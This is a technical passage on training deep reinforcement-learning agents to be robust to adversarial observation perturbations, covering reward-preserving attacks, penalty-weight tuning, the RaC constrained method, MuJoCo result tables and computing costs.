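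Raising the budget gradually does not guarantee stability. The version of WocaR for soft actor-critic, described earlier, learned well at first but collapsed as the budget grew. A gradual increase is also not always necessary. The RaC methods that Andam and colleagues proposed in 2026 used the full budget from the start and still converged on all three test tasks. These methods adjust the penalty weight during training, which may serve the same purpose as raising the budget gradually.

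### Keeping the reward attainable

A perturbation budget that is the same in every state can be too large in some states and too small in others. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can lose nearly all the information in its observations and still recover, but the same perturbation makes crossing the bridge practically impossible. If the bridge is the only route to the reward, the agent almost never receives the reward that would teach it to cross.

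The paper's remedy is to limit the attack during training so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the value at stake remains attainable. Let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best value that any policy can achieve after a given action without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best value under the strongest attack. A permitted attack must leave some policy with a value of at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

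If the two values are 100 and 0 and $\alpha = 0.6$, an agent that has adapted to the attack must still be able to achieve a value of 60. On open ground, the agent may manage this even under the full perturbation budget, but on the bridge it can do so only if the perturbation is small.

A deep reinforcement-learning agent cannot compute these best values, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the current policy instead. A critic estimates that policy's return for each perturbation size. At every step, the method checks 40 sizes and finds the largest that keeps the estimated return above the limit. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below this maximum.

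The fraction $\alpha$ also affects how cautious the agent becomes. The agent accepts a lower clean return if its worst-case return rises by more than roughly $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the drop in clean return. At $\alpha = 0.6$ this factor is 1.5. In the earlier route example, the detour lowers the clean return by 2 and raises the worst-case return by 108, so the agent would take it. The factor plays the same role as $1/\kappa$ in WocaR.

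The experiments started from a trained soft actor-critic agent on HalfCheetah and trained it for 30 million more steps, with three random seeds per setting. Agents trained with one fixed perturbation size were robust mainly at that size. Agents trained at $\alpha = 0.6$ had a higher return than agents trained with random sizes, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. These results support the idea, but they cover only one task, and the main tests used the same gradient attack as the training. The method is a form of attack-driven training, but the same idea could be used with a penalty, by making the perturbation set smaller in states such as the bridge.

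### Variation between training runs

Two runs with identical settings can produce very different agents, because small random differences in the first batches change the data in all later ones. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 SA-PPO agents per task, and Liang and colleagues reported an agent with medium performance out of 30.

The "plus or minus" figures in most results tables do not measure this variation. The bound-trained SA-PPO agent on Hopper had a clean return of 3,704 with a standard deviation of only 2.2, but that was over 50 episodes of one agent, so it does not show how well another agent trained with the same settings would walk.

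Suppose the returns of two methods under attack are normally distributed across training runs, each with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the better method averages 500 more. Comparing one agent from each method then ranks the methods wrongly 36 per cent of the time. Comparing the averages of 15 agents from each reduces this to 9 per cent.

Learned attackers also vary between runs. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, using three random seeds for each of 776 combinations of settings.

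### Choosing the penalty weight

If the penalty weight is too small, the policy stays sensitive, as probably happened to the selected SA agent on Walker2d in the 2026 tests. Too large a weight suppresses reactions that the task requires. In the earlier steering example, a weight of 12 would reduce the correction from 3 degrees per metre to 0.75.

The right weight also depends on the scale of the ordinary loss. DDPG's policy loss is the negative of the critic's value estimate. An ordinary DDPG agent on Hopper earns about 3.3 per step, for a discounted value of up to about 330. The penalty is the distance between two actions, which cannot exceed about 3.5 for Hopper's three joints. A weight near 100 therefore makes the two terms similar in size, consistent with the range of 30 to 1,000 that Zhang and colleagues searched. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would require a weight ten times as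 large to keep the same balance.

For Reacher and Inverted Pendulum, the search covered only penalty weights from 0.1 to 3, and the stated reason was the low dimensionality of these tasks. But Reacher has 11 state coordinates, the same number as Hopper. Reacher's much smaller rewards are a more likely reason for the smaller weights.

Researchers usually choose the weight by grid search, training agents with several values and comparing the results. Andam and colleagues tried four weights for SA, three learning rates for each of the two networks, and two exploration settings. Training every combination with three seeds would require 216 agents per task.

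### RaC: a limit on the loss instead of a fixed weight

Robustness as a Constraint (RaC) adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training. The user specifies the largest acceptable loss of return, and the weight rises while the estimated loss exceeds this limit.

1. Choose a tolerance $\eta$, such as 20 per cent. The largest acceptable loss is $\Delta = \eta\,|J|$, where $J$ is the current policy's clean return.
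2. Collect a batch of ordinary episodes and compute an upper bound $C$ on the return that an attack could take away. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use the corrected SA bound and the RADIAL bound described earlier.
3. Update the policy to increase the clean return and reduce $C$, with $\lambda$ as the weight on $C$.
4. Update the weight once per batch, with a learning rate $\nu$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \Delta)\}.$$

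Suppose the clean return is 100 and the tolerance is 20 per cent, so that $\Delta = 20$. If $C$ is 50 and $\nu$ is 0.001, the weight rises by 0.03 per batch. If $C$ later falls to 15, the weight drops by 0.005 per batch.

A third version, RaC-Mono, requires the worst-case return not to fall from one policy update to the next. Its constraint combines WocaR's worst-case value with an SA penalty.

The bounds contain constants near 20,000, which RaC offsets by gradient balancing. Before each policy update, it multiplies the gradient of $C$ by

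$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J \rVert}{\lVert \nabla C \rVert},$$

which makes it as long as the gradient of the return. If the two gradients have lengths of 2 and 400, $\beta$ is 0.005. A weight of 0.1 then means that the penalty pushes a tenth as hard as the return. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change this ratio, so balancing solves the problem of units.

The tolerance is harder to interpret. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, the clean return cannot exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, while RaC-SA's bound is $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation distance. To meet the constraint, the average distance must therefore be at most $\eta(1-\gamma)/2$. At a tolerance of 20 per cent and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.001, whereas the KL bounds on the 2020 SA-PPO agents for Hopper and Walker2d allow distances of about 0.2. A useful policy will rarely meet this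 limit, so the weight may rise to the maximum that Andam and colleagues set, between 0.05 and 1, and stay there. RaC would then be close to a fixed weight with gradient balancing.

The implementation also leaves out the terms for changes between successive policies. With rewards of size at most 1, an average distance of 0.01 between successive policies could in theory let the loss exceed the tolerance by up to 400, which is more than the largest possible loss of 200. In the tests, the tolerance did not predict the actual loss. On Hopper, the reported RaC-SA agent had a tolerance of 20 per cent but lost 53 per cent of its return. On HalfCheetah, the agent had a tolerance of 50 per cent and lost 4 per cent.

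### What RaC gained and lost

The next table compares each RaC method with the fixed-weight method that uses the same terms. It gives the clean return, then the lowest return under RS, SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
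| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

One RaC method had the highest attacked return on HalfCheetah, and another had the highest on both Hopper and Walker2d. RaC-SA's attacked return was higher than its fixed-weight counterpart's by 1,006 on HalfCheetah and 3,465 on Walker2d, where the fixed weight was probably too small. On Hopper, RaC-SA lost 1,280 of clean return without becoming more robust. RaC-Radial scored 886 lower than its fixed-weight counterpart on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Mono scored 2,841 lower than its own on Walker2d.

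Andam and colleagues also tested three tolerances under the RS attack alone.

| Task and method | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

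A tolerance of 20 per cent was the most consistent choice. On Hopper and Walker2d, both methods did worst at 50 per cent. This would be surprising if the weight always reached the same maximum, so the tolerance probably has some effect. RaC-Radial's score of 888 on HalfCheetah is so far below the neighbouring scores that it may reflect a failed training run rather than an overly strict tolerance.

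The main results use the best tolerance for each task. Using 20 per cent everywhere would have lowered the returns under RS by at most 8 per cent, so this choice matters little. RaC still needs tuning, however. Its search covered 48 combinations of three tolerances, four learning rates for the weight and four maximum weights, compared with only four fixed weights. The extra attempts may account for some of RaC's advantage.

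### Computing costs

Liang and colleagues trained DQN agents for 6 million frames on the same hardware. SA-DQN took about 35 hours, RADIAL-DQN 17 and WocaR-DQN 18. Most of the difference is probably because SA-DQN uses tighter bounds that take longer to compute. Oikarinen and colleagues describe RADIAL as roughly six times as fast to train as SA-DQN, but they also report total times, including ordinary training, of 17 hours for RADIAL and 35 for SA-DQN.

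Training is much faster on MuJoCo. In the 2026 tests, the fixed-weight methods took 2.2 to 2.8 hours per agent. RaC-SA took 2.5 hours, RaC-Radial 3.0 and RaC-Mono 3.2. Gradient balancing added about 19 minutes to SA and 29 minutes to RADIAL with SA.

Testing an agent takes far more computation than training it, because attackers must be trained against it. Training the full set of attackers against one agent on one task took 1,382 processor hours: 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for RS. Testing eight methods on three tasks took about 33,000 processor hours.

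Running the full set of attacks on all 216 agents in the SA grid would take about 34 processor years for a single task. The screening described earlier, with 40 RS attackers, takes about 16 processor hours per agent, which makes the search practical.
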